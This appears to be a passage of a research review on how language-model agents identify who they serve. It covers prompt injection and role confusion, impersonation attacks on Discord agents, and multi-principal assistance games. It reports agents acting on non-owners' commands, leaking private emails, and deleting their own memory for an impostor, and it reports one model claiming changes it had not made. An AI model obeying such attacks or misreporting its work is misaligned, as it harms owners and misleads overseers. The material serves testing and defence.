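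A direction fitted to the difference between obeyed and resisted attacks worked better, lowering the attacks' success rate to 21.2 per cent on Qwen and 19.5 per cent on Llama. That direction might represent a mistake about the source, but it might equally represent the decision to obey, so this result does not help to choose between the explanations.

The failure of the first direction is a reason not to assume that a signal that can be read from a model causes its behaviour. It does not refute Ye and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. All the prompts that defined the first direction were user messages, so the direction captured whether the user wanted a command carried out, not which role tag surrounded it. In a simpler set of tests, editing along this direction had lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen from 46 to 26 per cent, so it may matter in some settings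 and not in others. Nobody seems to have edited userness itself during an attack.

Other replies to the role-confusion work have added little evidence. Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) and Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) recommended it in June 2026 without testing it, and there seems to be no published rebuttal.

### A mark on the model's own messages

Edits to a different internal signal did change behaviour. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether models distinguish their own earlier messages from other people's. They placed the same short, neutral description in an assistant, user or system message and compared the hidden states. The descriptions contained no instructions, role names, "I" or "you", so only the role could make the hidden states differ.

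For each layer they computed

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

Here $D_{US}$ is the distance between a text's hidden states as a user message and as a system message, and the other two distances compare the assistant version with each of these. A small $R_A$ means that the user and system versions are close to each other and far from the assistant version. Li and colleagues computed the corresponding ratios for the user and system versions. They counted a layer as marking the model's own messages if $R_A$ was the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80 per cent of the held-out texts.

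Of 25 open-weight models, 13 had such a mark beyond the first third of their layers. When asked, seven of those 13 could also identify the message as their own, but no model without the mark could.

To edit the mark, the researchers found the eight directions at each layer in which the assistant and user versions differed most. They removed the mark by giving an assistant message the values along these directions that the same text had as a user message, and installed it by doing the reverse. They tried this on six models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. After removal, the models claimed their own messages at most 7 per cent of the time. Installation made them claim some of the user's messages, though the effect varied widely. Edits in random directions had much less effect.

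A number-guessing game tested whether the mark affects more than answers about authorship. One message announces that its writer has chosen a secret number. If the model wrote the message, it should tell the user to start guessing, and if the user wrote it, the model should guess. Nobody asks the model who wrote the message. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often the model acted as the player with the secret number. Paired figures come from two slightly different versions of the rules.

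| Model | Mark removed from its own message | Mark added to the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | −53, −36 | +56, +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −100 | +20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no written reasoning | 0, 0 | +5, +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | −41, −4 | 0, 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8, 0 | +52, +66 |

Random edits moved the figures by at most 2 points. The words were identical before and after each edit, so in these models an internal record of who sent a message helps determine the role the model takes. The zeros show that other factors also influence the role. Two other models failed to tell the sources apart in the game even before any edit, so the researchers did not test the edits on them there.

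### Whether the two findings conflict

Ye and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore role tags, whereas Li and colleagues find that a tag leaves a mark that changes behaviour. The choice of models cannot explain the difference, since both groups studied gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

The difference in texts probably explains the difference in results. Li and colleagues used neutral descriptions, so style never contradicted the tag. Ye and colleagues also trained their probes on neutral text, and the probes could only have worked if tags left a detectable trace there. Their striking results appeared only when they scored text with a strong style. Both sets of results fit a model that combines several cues to the source, relying on the tag when no other cue is informative and more on style when the two disagree.

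Li and colleagues also studied a different boundary, the one between a model's own messages and everyone else's. An injected instruction crosses the boundary between user and tool, and they did not test tool messages. In the models with the mark, user and system versions of a text lay close together, so a model may clearly distinguish its own messages from others' without clearly distinguishing between outside speakers.

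One of their control experiments suggests that the mark can depend on something other than the role's name. Qwen3.8-27B's chat template adds an empty reasoning block to the model's own messages. When the model answered without reasoning, leaving out this block reduced the probability that it claimed its own message from 79 to 10 per cent. In that mode, the model had been relying mostly on formatting that accompanies the assistant role. This formatting is a safer cue than style as long as the application strips it from outside text.

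Combining the two methods would give the missing test. A researcher could put a user-like command in a tool result, find the directions in which user and tool versions of neutral text differ, and set the command's values along those directions to match tool text. If the agent then obeyed the command much less often but still carried out its real user's requests, it had probably been mistaking the command's source. If it obeyed as often as before, it was probably obeying for another reason.

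### Evidence of knowing obedience

Some agents seem to recognise an attack and still go along with it. Gupta and Tembey report that Dong and colleagues studied 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injected instruction and a probe had flagged it. In 47 per cent of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. In another 31 per cent, it did not discuss the risk.

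The 47 per cent figure shows that a small model, at least, can recognise danger without acting on it. It doesn't measure how often the model knowingly obeyed a command that wasn't from its user. A model that took no defensive action may have carried on with the user's task, and a model that called a command risky may still have attributed it to the user.

In Gupta and Tembey's comparison, probes trained to detect that a prompt contained an injection were better at distinguishing resisted attacks from harmless text than at distinguishing successful attacks from harmless text. On Qwen, one such probe had an AUC of 0.90 for resisted attacks and 0.64 for successful ones. A model may recognise and refuse blatant attacks but miss subtler ones, which then succeed.

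In the 1,000 trials, gpt-oss-20b obeyed only 2 per cent of the commands with the lowest userness. It should have obeyed more of them if it often followed commands that it did not attribute to the user. Mistaken identification is therefore the better explanation for that model and that command. It may not be the better explanation when a command looks harmless, because an agent might follow such a command whoever wrote it.

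A developer with access to a model's hidden states can look for both failures. When the model obeys a command, high userness suggests that it mistook the command's source, while low userness suggests that it had some other reason to obey. The developer should first check the probe on correctly tagged conversations from the same application. They should also ask the model where the command came from, because neither the probe nor the model's answer is reliable alone.

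### Sounding like a user as a proxy

The evidence that language models use resemblance to a user as a proxy for authority comes from two experiments. The four-model comparison shows that user-like writing raises userness even under a tool tag, but it did not measure obedience. The 1,000 trials link userness to obedience, but they varied the claimed source, not the writing style. It is reasonable to expect that models would also obey a command more often if it were written in a user's style, but neither experiment tested this directly.

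The badge example does not fully explain why a model would learn to use style as a proxy, because a role tag, unlike the badge, always identifies the channel correctly. But if style identifies the channel almost as reliably, training does little to stop the model from relying on it, and what the model learned earlier can determine which cue it uses.

The history of chat models suggests what that earlier learning might be. Ye and colleagues recount that models around 2020 had no role tags, and people got useful answers by typing "User:" and "Assistant:" before each turn. The labels worked because the models had learned from text containing dialogue. Typed labels were then the usual way to mark a speaker, and models still learn from text containing dialogue before they are trained on role tags.

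Training can change how strongly a model marks its sources. Qwen3.8-27B marks its own messages as distinct, but two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture do not. Li and colleagues suspect that this marking develops when training rewards a model for keeping its own records separate from everything else it reads, as agent training does. They have not tested this by comparing the same model before and after such training.

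The confusion can also arise without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude models write something that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as a real instruction. Agents often need a user's permission before a risky step, so an agent that makes this mistake could act on approval it wrote itself.

Userness measures resemblance to users in general, so it cannot show whether a model can distinguish an agent's owner from other people who write under the user role.

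## Testing an agent with strangers and impersonators

The Discord agents that Shapira et al. studied took messages from owners, colleagues and strangers. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat services and other tools. Four of them, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Two others, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

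OpenClaw stores an agent's instructions, memory and notes about its owner in text files, and adds the main ones to the model's input at every turn. Each agent's files therefore identified its owner. But the agent could edit those files, so anyone who persuaded it to do so could change who was listed as the owner.

### Requests from people who were not the owner

Doug and Mira were Andy's agents. Natalie, who had no authority over either, asked them to list, create and transfer files, show what files contained, run shell commands, use internet services and disclose emails that might be private. They carried out most of these requests without involving Andy, even when a request had no clear purpose and did not benefit him, such as finding a way to put one of Natalie's images on the web.

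According to Shapira and colleagues, the agents refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to transfer their configuration files. Their refusals were also inconsistent. When Natalie separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although they had the same owner and ran on the same model. Doug also refused Aditya's request to arrange a meeting with Andy, but revealed Andy's private email address in the process.

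The agents' responses depended heavily on how a request was worded. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in an email, but then forwarded the whole email, including the number. Aditya rejected Ash's other suggestions and accused it of breaching privacy. Ash apologised, then handed over its table of emails.

An agent that refuses whatever looks harmful and does everything else could produce this record without identifying anyone. A refusal is evidence that the agent identified the requester only if it would have carried out the same request from its owner.

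### The same false name in two channels

In another test, a researcher who did not own Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives every account a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID was not Chris's and refused again.

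The researcher then used the same false name in a new private channel, and this time Ash accepted it. On the researcher's instructions, Ash prepared to shut down its system, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

In the original channel, Ash could compare the account's ID with those on earlier messages. The new channel had no earlier messages, and Ash's suspicions about the account did not carry over. Ash also had no record of Chris's user ID, so it could not use the ID alone to check whether the sender was Chris. It relied on the display name and the tone of the conversation. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's instructions, but note that this works only on platforms with stable IDs.

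Ash's refusal in the original channel is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because Ash may have recognised an account it had just turned away, which does not require knowing which account belongs to Chris. A tester could check this by using the copied name in the original channel, on an account that Ash had never encountered. The researchers' comparison changed the channel and the available history together.

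A successful impersonation can also have effects outside the chat where it happens. Because OpenClaw adds the agent's files to its input at every turn, an edit made in one private chat can affect its behaviour in all the others. After the two weeks, Natalie used the same kind of impersonation to tell Ash about an invented emergency and blame it on a fictitious person. Ash emailed the accusation to its full mailing list, and within minutes several recipients were asking Natalie about it.

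### The attempts that failed

Shapira and colleagues also describe attacks that the agents resisted. One agent refused to pass on a fake system notice to other agents, to follow instructions hidden in an image, or to accept invented administrator tags as proof of authority. It kept refusing through more than 14 variations. An agent also refused to forge an email's sender address, even when Natalie called the request a harmless exercise. These requests would be improper from almost anyone, so the refusals are little evidence of whether the agents could identify their owners.

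Jarvis had given Aditya private emails, but it refused to alter the stored copies when Aditya claimed that a bank account number was wrong. It was dealing with the same person both times, so it must have been responding to the request itself.

Gabriele tested identification more directly by emailing Doug and Mira from Gabriele's own address, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim. They asked Andy's Discord account for confirmation and treated its reply as proof, but an impostor controlling that account would have given the same reply, so it was no evidence either way. Each agent also took the other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same account. They rejected every alternative proof Gabriele offered. This was sensible because Gabriele controlled those proofs, but an owner who really had lost access would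 have had no way to regain the agents' trust.

In another case, the agents helped each other without being asked. After Natalie asked for a file to be moved, Doug warned Mira that Natalie was making the same series of requests to both of them, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests from her.

Gabriele's attempt differed from the successful attack on Ash in its channel, its story and its request, as well as in the model, so we can't conclude from these results that Claude Opus 4.6 resists impersonators and Kimi K2.5 does not.

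### What the agents lacked

Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents had no *stakeholder model*, a coherent representation of whom they serve, whom they are merely talking to, who else their actions might affect and what they owe each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively". The researchers add that the agents had neither a self-model for recognizing when a task exceeded their competence nor a reliable private space for deliberation. Ash, for example, once promised to reply only by email while posting about the matter in a public channel.

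Some episodes fit more than one of these explanations. In one, a researcher named Alex demanded that Ash leave the Discord server, and Ash agreed to go. Chris, Ash's owner, then told it to stay, and it immediately agreed. Ash may have recognised Chris's authority, or it may have been following the latest speaker.

The researchers distinguish contingent faults, which better engineering could probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different kind of system. They put prompt injection in the fundamental group because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of token, and they count the impersonation of Chris as an example. Calling those tokens "indistinguishable" is too strong, since the measurements inside models show that they represent some information about sources. The impersonation also looks largely contingent, because Ash recognised the message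 as an instruction but lacked a reliable way to tell who had sent it.

Ordinary software can make the same mistake. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a list of approved senders that accepted changeable display names as well as fixed account IDs, so anyone on the chat service could get past it by taking an approved person's name. The developers fixed this by removing the name check, without changing any language model. This kind of fix establishes which account sent a message, but the agent must still give that fact more weight than a persuasive story.

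Case studies like these are useful for finding unexpected failures. One episode can disprove the claim that an agent never obeys impostors, and a detailed log can show what information the agent was missing. But several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and Shapira and colleagues did not document every failed attempt. A failure rate therefore can't be calculated from the eleven main cases and five failed attempts they report.

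### How often agents obey people without authority

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, had 16 models carry out tasks in simulated apps. In one version of each task, the agent came across a message from someone else that contradicted the user's request, such as a friend asking for a payment to be sent elsewhere. Adding only this message made the agents fail an average of 42.2 per cent of the tasks they had passed without it.

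In runs where agents read the message, they acted on it between 29 per cent of the time (GPT-6 Astra) and 73 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash), so models newer than those in the Discord study still have the problem. Across all the models, agents acted on the message and reported success in 53 per cent of these runs, and stopped to explain that they could not finish in only 1.7 per cent. However, asking for confirmation would often have been the best response, and their instructions told them never to do it.

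The sender's relationship to the user made little difference. Agents obeyed roommates in 39 per cent of runs, coworkers and managers in 44 per cent and friends in 48 per cent. But different senders appeared in different tasks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a manager's title. The agents were also no more careful when more was at stake. They complied in 45 per cent of runs when the message involved money or credentials and in 46 per cent when it asked for something reversible.

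These figures do not establish that the agents mistook the sender for their principal. Lia and Dipta also tried ten tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents. In one, the user wants to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner, and a note on the friend's payment asks for any refund to go to a sister's account. An agent that follows the note may have identified its user correctly and assumed that the user would want to grant the request, which would be an error about the principal's goal.

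On those ten tasks, three models each obeyed such third-party requests in 24 to 34 of 40 runs. None ever obeyed AgentDojo's standard attack, which claims to come from the user. Ordinary requests from third parties were far more effective than impersonation. But the standard attack also asks for an unrelated payment and is publicly known, so developers may have trained their models to resist it.

Agents do much better when they have a clear rule and reliable information. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as customer-support agents. The agents were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed that the user had passed verification. Simulated users pressed for the change by claiming authority, citing sources, saying that others agreed, or repeating themselves.

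Five of the models never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98 per cent of verified requests. One of the five, Llama 3.3 70B, abandoned correct answers to factual questions almost every time a user challenged it. So giving way in an argument does not predict that an agent will break a rule about whom to obey. But the 960 conversations came from only thirty similar scenarios, and Basta and colleagues kept only those that a model handled correctly without pressure. The true failure rate in varied use could therefore be higher.

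The smallest model, Ministral 3B, did respond to claimed authority. It made the change without valid verification in 36 per cent of conversations in which the user claimed authority, compared with at most 5 per cent under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B rarely acted without verification, but it refused half of the verified requests and in another fifth said it had made the change when it hadn't.

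### When general compliance hides the effect of a claim

Other studies compare behaviour with and without a particular claim. *MemArena* (2026) had users falsely claim to own a personal memory assistant, or to have the owner's permission, when asking for information it should withhold. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) tested whether an appeal to authority or to an earlier agreement led agents to request actions their user had not approved. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) gave a coordinating agent other agents to consult, one of which was risky, and varied their displayed capability level.

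| Study and claim | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemArena*, owner or permission | Protected facts disclosed | 94–99% | 90–100% |
| *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, authority | Unapproved action requested | 100% | 100% |
| *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, earlier agreement | Unapproved action requested | 43% | 97% |
| *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, capability levels reversed | Risky agent consulted first | 12% | 34% |

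In the top two rows, the agents complied almost every time even without a claim of ownership or authority, so adding one could hardly increase compliance. These rows therefore do not show that the agents ignore such claims. A tester who tried only the false claim would see near-total compliance and might wrongly blame impersonation. The displayed label clearly mattered in the last row, though that row covers whom an agent consults rather than whom it obeys.

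Claiming authority can also backfire. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that attributing a request to a lawyer or a supreme court significantly raised refusals in three of four small models. Two of them refused more often with this framing than when the prompt openly tried to override their safety rules.

Sometimes any stated identity has an effect, regardless of rank. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five chat models gave answers averaging 188 words to anonymous users, 259 to patients, and 268 to physicians and researchers. Claiming expertise did not reduce the number of caveats. A test of whether a senior title increases compliance should therefore compare it with both an ordinary title and no title.

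### A test grid

To separate these influences, a tester can vary four factors independently.

| Factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Who is asking | The owner, a colleague without authority, a stranger |
| Claimed identity | The sender's own, somebody else's, someone with the owner's permission |
| Channel | A channel the owner has used, a new private chat, email |
| Harm | Harmless and reversible, reveals private information, deletes data or changes who controls the agent |

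The full grid has 81 combinations. The most informative ones swap the display names of the owner and a stranger while keeping the channel and request the same. The agent must be able to see each sender's account ID and have a record of the owner's. The table gives the behaviour to expect from three kinds of agent.

| Sender and displayed name | Checks the account ID | Trusts the name | Obeys everyone |
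|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, owner's name | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Owner, stranger's name | Complies | Refuses | Complies |
| Stranger, stranger's name | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| Stranger, owner's name | Refuses | Complies | Complies |

Real agents will fall between these extremes. Let $C_{sn}$ be the percentage of requests the agent carries out when the sender is $s$ and the displayed name is $n$, with $o$ for the owner and $x$ for the stranger. The average effects of real authority and of the name are

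$$A = \frac{(C_{oo} - C_{xo}) + (C_{ox} - C_{xx})}{2}$$

$$N = \frac{(C_{oo} - C_{ox}) + (C_{xo} - C_{xx})}{2}$$

Suppose an agent carries out 95 per cent of the owner's requests when they appear under the owner's name and 40 per cent when they appear under a stranger's. It carries out 10 per cent of the stranger's requests under the stranger's name and 70 per cent under the owner's. Real authority raises compliance by 27.5 percentage points on average and the owner's name raises it by 57.5, so the agent relies mainly on the name. The tester should also report the raw percentages, because an agent that obeys everyone and one that refuses everyone both score zero on these two measures.

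Running the comparison with and without the owner's ID in the agent's instructions shows whether missing information is part of the problem. If the agent ignores false names only when it has the ID, it had been relying on names because it had nothing better. If it still follows false names when it has the ID, it is using the name as a proxy for authority despite having better evidence.

The tester should compare the agent's responses to its owner and to other people separately at each level of harm. An agent that refuses destructive requests from everyone, including its owner, is responding only to the harm, so its refusal of strangers' requests doesn't show that it recognises its owner. The owner also needs to state beforehand what other people may ask for, because otherwise there is no right answer when a visitor requests something harmless.

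Whether the agent can check a claim also matters. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) uses four levels of difficulty. A relative might claim, for example, that someone is in hospital. At the two easier levels, the agent can call people and look up records. At the third, it cannot reach anyone, and at the hardest, an accomplice answers and confirms the story. Only the step from the third level to the fourth changes the agent's ability to check while holding constant what the impostor knows, so it gives the cleanest comparison. The hardest level also reproduces the trap that Doug and Mira overlooked when they tried to verify Andy's Discord account by messaging that same account.

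Each trial should start from a fresh copy of the agent with the same files and memory. Otherwise, earlier refusals or warnings from other agents, like Doug's to Mira, will affect later trials. To test how history affects the agent, the tester can give some copies a record of an earlier refusal and vary whether the record is included independently of the channel.

Measuring compliance rates also takes many more trials than a few researchers can run by hand. A tester needs about 140 independent conversations in each of the two conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 5 to 15 per cent. Simulated users can hold these conversations in a copy of the real system with dummy accounts, where a successful impostor can do no harm.

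## Handling several principals at once

Ash had one owner, so there was a right answer whenever two people wanted different things from it. A family robot, a team's calendar assistant or an agent in a company chat may have several people with legitimate authority over it. Identifying them is then only part of the task, because the agent also needs a rule for when they disagree. The rule can be an order, so that a manager's instruction beats an intern's, or a weighting, so that everybody's wishes count for something:

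$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i U_i(a)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of principal $i$, and $U_i(a)$ measures how well action $a$ serves that person. The weights replace the earlier formula's probabilities that each party is the principal, but they do not represent uncertainty. An agent that is unsure which of two people it works for can check, but checking does not resolve a conflict between two people it works for.

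Suppose Dana and Eli have equal authority over an agent that must choose one of three options. The values come from *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020).

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Dana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Value to Eli | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The agent should choose B, although neither person would pick it alone. An agent that serves whoever speaks first will choose A or C, which amounts to giving one person a weight of 1 and the other 0. This failure is easy to miss because the favored person really is a principal, so the agent could pass every test with strangers and impersonators.

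### The multi-principal assistance game

Fickinger and colleagues extend the single-human assistance game to N people and one robot. Each person has private preferences, and the robot, which doesn't know them at the start, tries to maximise a combination of them. The paper uses the sum, but mentions the minimum as an alternative, which would judge each plan by the person it serves worst. Somebody has to choose between these rules before the robot can start, and the rules can favour different plans. If one plan is worth 10 to Dana and 1 to Eli, and another is worth 5 to each, the sum favours the first and the minimum favours the second.

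With a single human, the human and the robot want the same thing, so the human's best move is to teach the robot well. With several people, the robot works for their total benefit, while each person works for their own. Suppose a robot sets the heating to the average of the temperatures that two people demonstrate. Dana wants 21 degrees and Eli sets 18. If Dana honestly sets 21, the room will be at 19.5. If Dana sets 24, the room will be at the 21 degrees Dana wants.

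The same weakness affects a widely used method of learning from demonstrations, in which the robot matches the average features of what people show it. Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that quickly finds a misleading demonstration that benefits the person giving it, so computational difficulty does not prevent this manipulation. In a grid-world experiment in an earlier paper with the same title (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), a simulated person did best by being honest when the other person's preferences overlapped with their own and by misleading the robot when those preferences were opposed.

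### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that the problem extends beyond particular methods. A procedure is straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. He showed that a straightforward procedure must either limit the possible outcomes to two or let one person decide. The theorem assumes that the procedure does not use chance, that people may have any preferences over the outcomes, and that they care only about the outcome.

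In 1978, he extended the result to procedures that use chance. Apart from a technical condition, a straightforward procedure must be a lottery among procedures, each of which either allows only two outcomes or lets one person choose. One example is drawing a name at random and giving that person their favourite option. Nobody gains by lying, but Dana and Eli would never get option B, so the total would always be 0.6 instead of 0.8.

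If each person's satisfaction only falls as the temperature moves away from their favourite, a robot setting the temperature for three people can choose the middle request, and nobody gains by exaggerating. Charging people for their influence on the outcome is another known way to discourage exaggeration. Fickinger and colleagues use neither approach, because real tasks often have several separate good outcomes and their model involves no payments.

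An agent that uses a cue to choose which one person to serve resembles the dictatorship in Gibbard's theorem. Its users have no reason to misstate what they want, but they have a reason to compete to display the cue, for instance by rushing to speak first.

### How costly demonstrations discourage lying

In the earlier paper's "bandit apprentice" game, people give up some of their own reward if they mislead the robot. ("Bandit" refers to slot machines, and each option is an "arm".) Before the robot acts, each person pulls arms several times and receives whatever those arms are worth to them. The robot sees which arms they pull but not what they receive. In one version, it counts each person's most-pulled arm as a vote and pulls the arm with the most votes, breaking ties at random.

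In an invented example with three people, Farah values A at 0.45, B at 0.42 and C at 0.13, while one of the others votes for B and the other for C. If Farah votes for A, the three-way tie is worth (0.45 + 0.42 + 0.13) / 3 = 0.333 to Farah on average. If Farah votes for B, B wins and is worth 0.42, so Farah gains 0.087 by lying. But Farah loses 0.03 with each pull of B instead of A, and the lie works only if B gets more than half of Farah's pulls.

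| Pulls Farah makes | Pulls of B needed | Cost of the lie | Gain from the lie | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only announces a vote | 0 | 0 | 0.087 | Lie |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.087 | Lie |
| 3 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.087 | Lie |
| 5 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.087 | Be honest |

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under this voting rule, honesty is everyone's best strategy if the number of pulls is greater than $2C/\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the most that any arm is worth to anyone and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gap between a person's best and second-best arms. For Farah, that means more than 30 pulls. This threshold is higher than the one in the table because it allows for the largest gain any lie could bring.

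Both figures assume that the robot acts only once. If it acts 100 times on what it has learned, Farah gains 8.7 by lying instead of 0.087, and honesty does not become the better choice until Farah has to make nearly 580 pulls. People who teach an assistant briefly and then use it for years are much closer to this case.

The robot may also learn too little from honest demonstrations. Dana would always pull A and Eli would always pull C, so the robot would never learn that both find B acceptable. Fickinger and colleagues propose rewarding people only the first time they choose each option, so that they choose options in order from best to worst. The robot then picks an option at random, usually favouring those that people ranked highly. There is a proven limit on how badly this method can do, but it is loose. For Dana and Eli, the robot would choose B about 30 per cent of the time, no more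 often than if it guessed blindly among the three options.

### The collegial mechanism

The later paper turns the cost of lying into a general condition. It assumes that people demonstrate their preferences by doing real work whose results matter to them. Person $i$ then chooses what to demonstrate by maximising

$$\beta R_i(\text{own work}) + \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\text{robot's action})\right]$$

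where $R_i$ is the person's reward, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance, and $\beta$ is the importance of the person's own work relative to the robot's action. Fickinger and colleagues call a setting collegial if people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work.

Suppose that rewards are whole numbers and the robot's action is worth at most $M$ to anyone. Honest work is then everyone's best strategy whenever $\beta > M$. A dishonest demonstration gives up at least 1 unit of reward from the person's own work, which counts as $\beta$ units, and nothing the robot does can repay more than $M$. (The paper caps the reward for each step, but in a task with many steps the argument needs a cap on the total.)

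This condition is demanding because, if rewards run from 0 to 10, people's own work must matter more than ten times as much as what the robot does. That may be true when a robot helps a little with a job people are doing anyway, but it is unlikely when people use an agent to avoid doing the work, and control over that agent matters much more.

Smaller costs still help. With three voters and three options, a person could gain by misreporting for one third of the possible sets of values when they only announce a vote. This falls to one ninth when they also live with one demonstration that matters as much as the robot's action. (The earlier paper gives one ninth as the reduction, but the geometry supports the later version, in which one ninth is what remains.)

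### Who belongs on the list

Fickinger and colleagues apply their argument to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues claim that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences for the writer. But that would also have changed who was teaching Tay. The pranksters arguably had no legitimate authority over the chatbot, and if so, the mistake was to treat them as principals at all.

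The game cannot address this mistake because it takes the list of N principals as given. An error in the list changes the outcome even if everyone is honest. If Dana opens three accounts and the robot counts each as a person, option A is worth 1.8 in total, B 1.6 and C 0.6, so the robot chooses A. Costly demonstrations do not prevent this, since Dana can honestly demonstrate the same preference through all three accounts. A developer still has to verify who the principals are before adding up what they want.

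### Language models with several users

Yang and colleagues also start from a weighted sum, but they add limits that no weighting can override:

$$\max_{a \in F} \sum_i w_i U_i(a)$$

The set $F$ contains only permitted actions. It excludes putting a lower-ranking person's request ahead of a conflicting one from someone higher up, and revealing information to anyone without permission to see it. The weights and permissions come from outside the model, so the tests measure whether a model complies with a stated policy. They don't measure whether it could find a fair compromise when there is no stated policy.

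Yang and colleagues tested three scenarios. In instruction following, the model must choose among requests from people with stated ranks and carry out those it accepts. In access control, the model guards something like a salary database and has a list of the people allowed to see it, while others try to persuade it to let them in. In meeting coordination, the model must find a time that suits every required participant, all of whom count equally. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the 26 models.

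| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping others out | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the best average score and the best meeting score. The models also differed in important ways that the average doesn't show. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked restricted information, but it failed to give about two fifths of authorised users what they were entitled to. A low leak rate alone doesn't show that a model can distinguish authorised users from outsiders, because a model that refused everyone would also leak nothing.

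To see how much the other people in the conversation mattered, Yang and colleagues repeated the access-control test with only one person speaking. GPT-5.2 then served 99.5 per cent of authorised users instead of 60.3 per cent, but its score for keeping unauthorised users out fell from 100 to 68.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for keeping them out rose from 78.3 to 89.6. The permissions were the same throughout, so these models' decisions about one person depended partly on who else was present, which a developer would miss by testing each user separately.

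Meeting coordination was the hardest scenario for most models. In one conversation, a participant named Rupert said he could not make Wednesday at 10:30 because of system maintenance. Llama-3-70B assured him it had found a time that also worked for him, then booked Wednesday at 10:30.

When Yang and colleagues had a single organiser speak for all the participants, using the same calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models they tested. They conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. But the organiser answered only from the calendars, so the change also removed the back-and-forth between participants. Language models played the participants, and success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having one reliable speaker instead of several erratic ones.

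### Merged user messages

An application can pass two people's messages to a model under separate roles, such as "userA" and "userB", or under one "user" role with the names written into the text. Yang and colleagues had to use one role because none of the interfaces they tested offered separate roles for different users. They write on their project page that merging users into one role prevents models from explicitly representing users' identities and authority.

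Merging people's messages removes the strongest evidence the model could have had about who wrote each one, which is a role tag set by the application. The names that remain are ordinary text, so users can forge them if the application does not filter what they type. For example, Eli can end a message with a new line that begins with Dana's name and grants Eli permission. The model then sees what look like separate messages from Eli and Dana.

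The speaker labels in Yang and colleagues' tests were accurate, and models did about equally well at access control whether the prompt marked each speaker with "says", a colon or explicit tags. Their scores therefore still show how models behave when the labels can be trusted. Giving each user a separate role would not be enough, since a model trained with only one user role would still have to learn what "userB" is entitled to. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on such assistants, reports that preference training commonly reduces people's feedback to a single overall objective. That gives a model little practice in keeping different users' aims separate.

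Speech makes the task harder. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for voice assistants, includes conversations in which someone seems to overrule another person's request but is correcting their own earlier request. To tell the difference, the assistant has to remember who asked for what.

Yang and colleagues report no comparison of speaking orders, and evidence from conversations among AI agents is mixed. In the debates in *When Order Matters*, speaking first increased an agent's influence. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), three language-model participants planned trips and rotated through the speaking positions. When their preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than from the first, perhaps because later speakers had heard what the others wanted.

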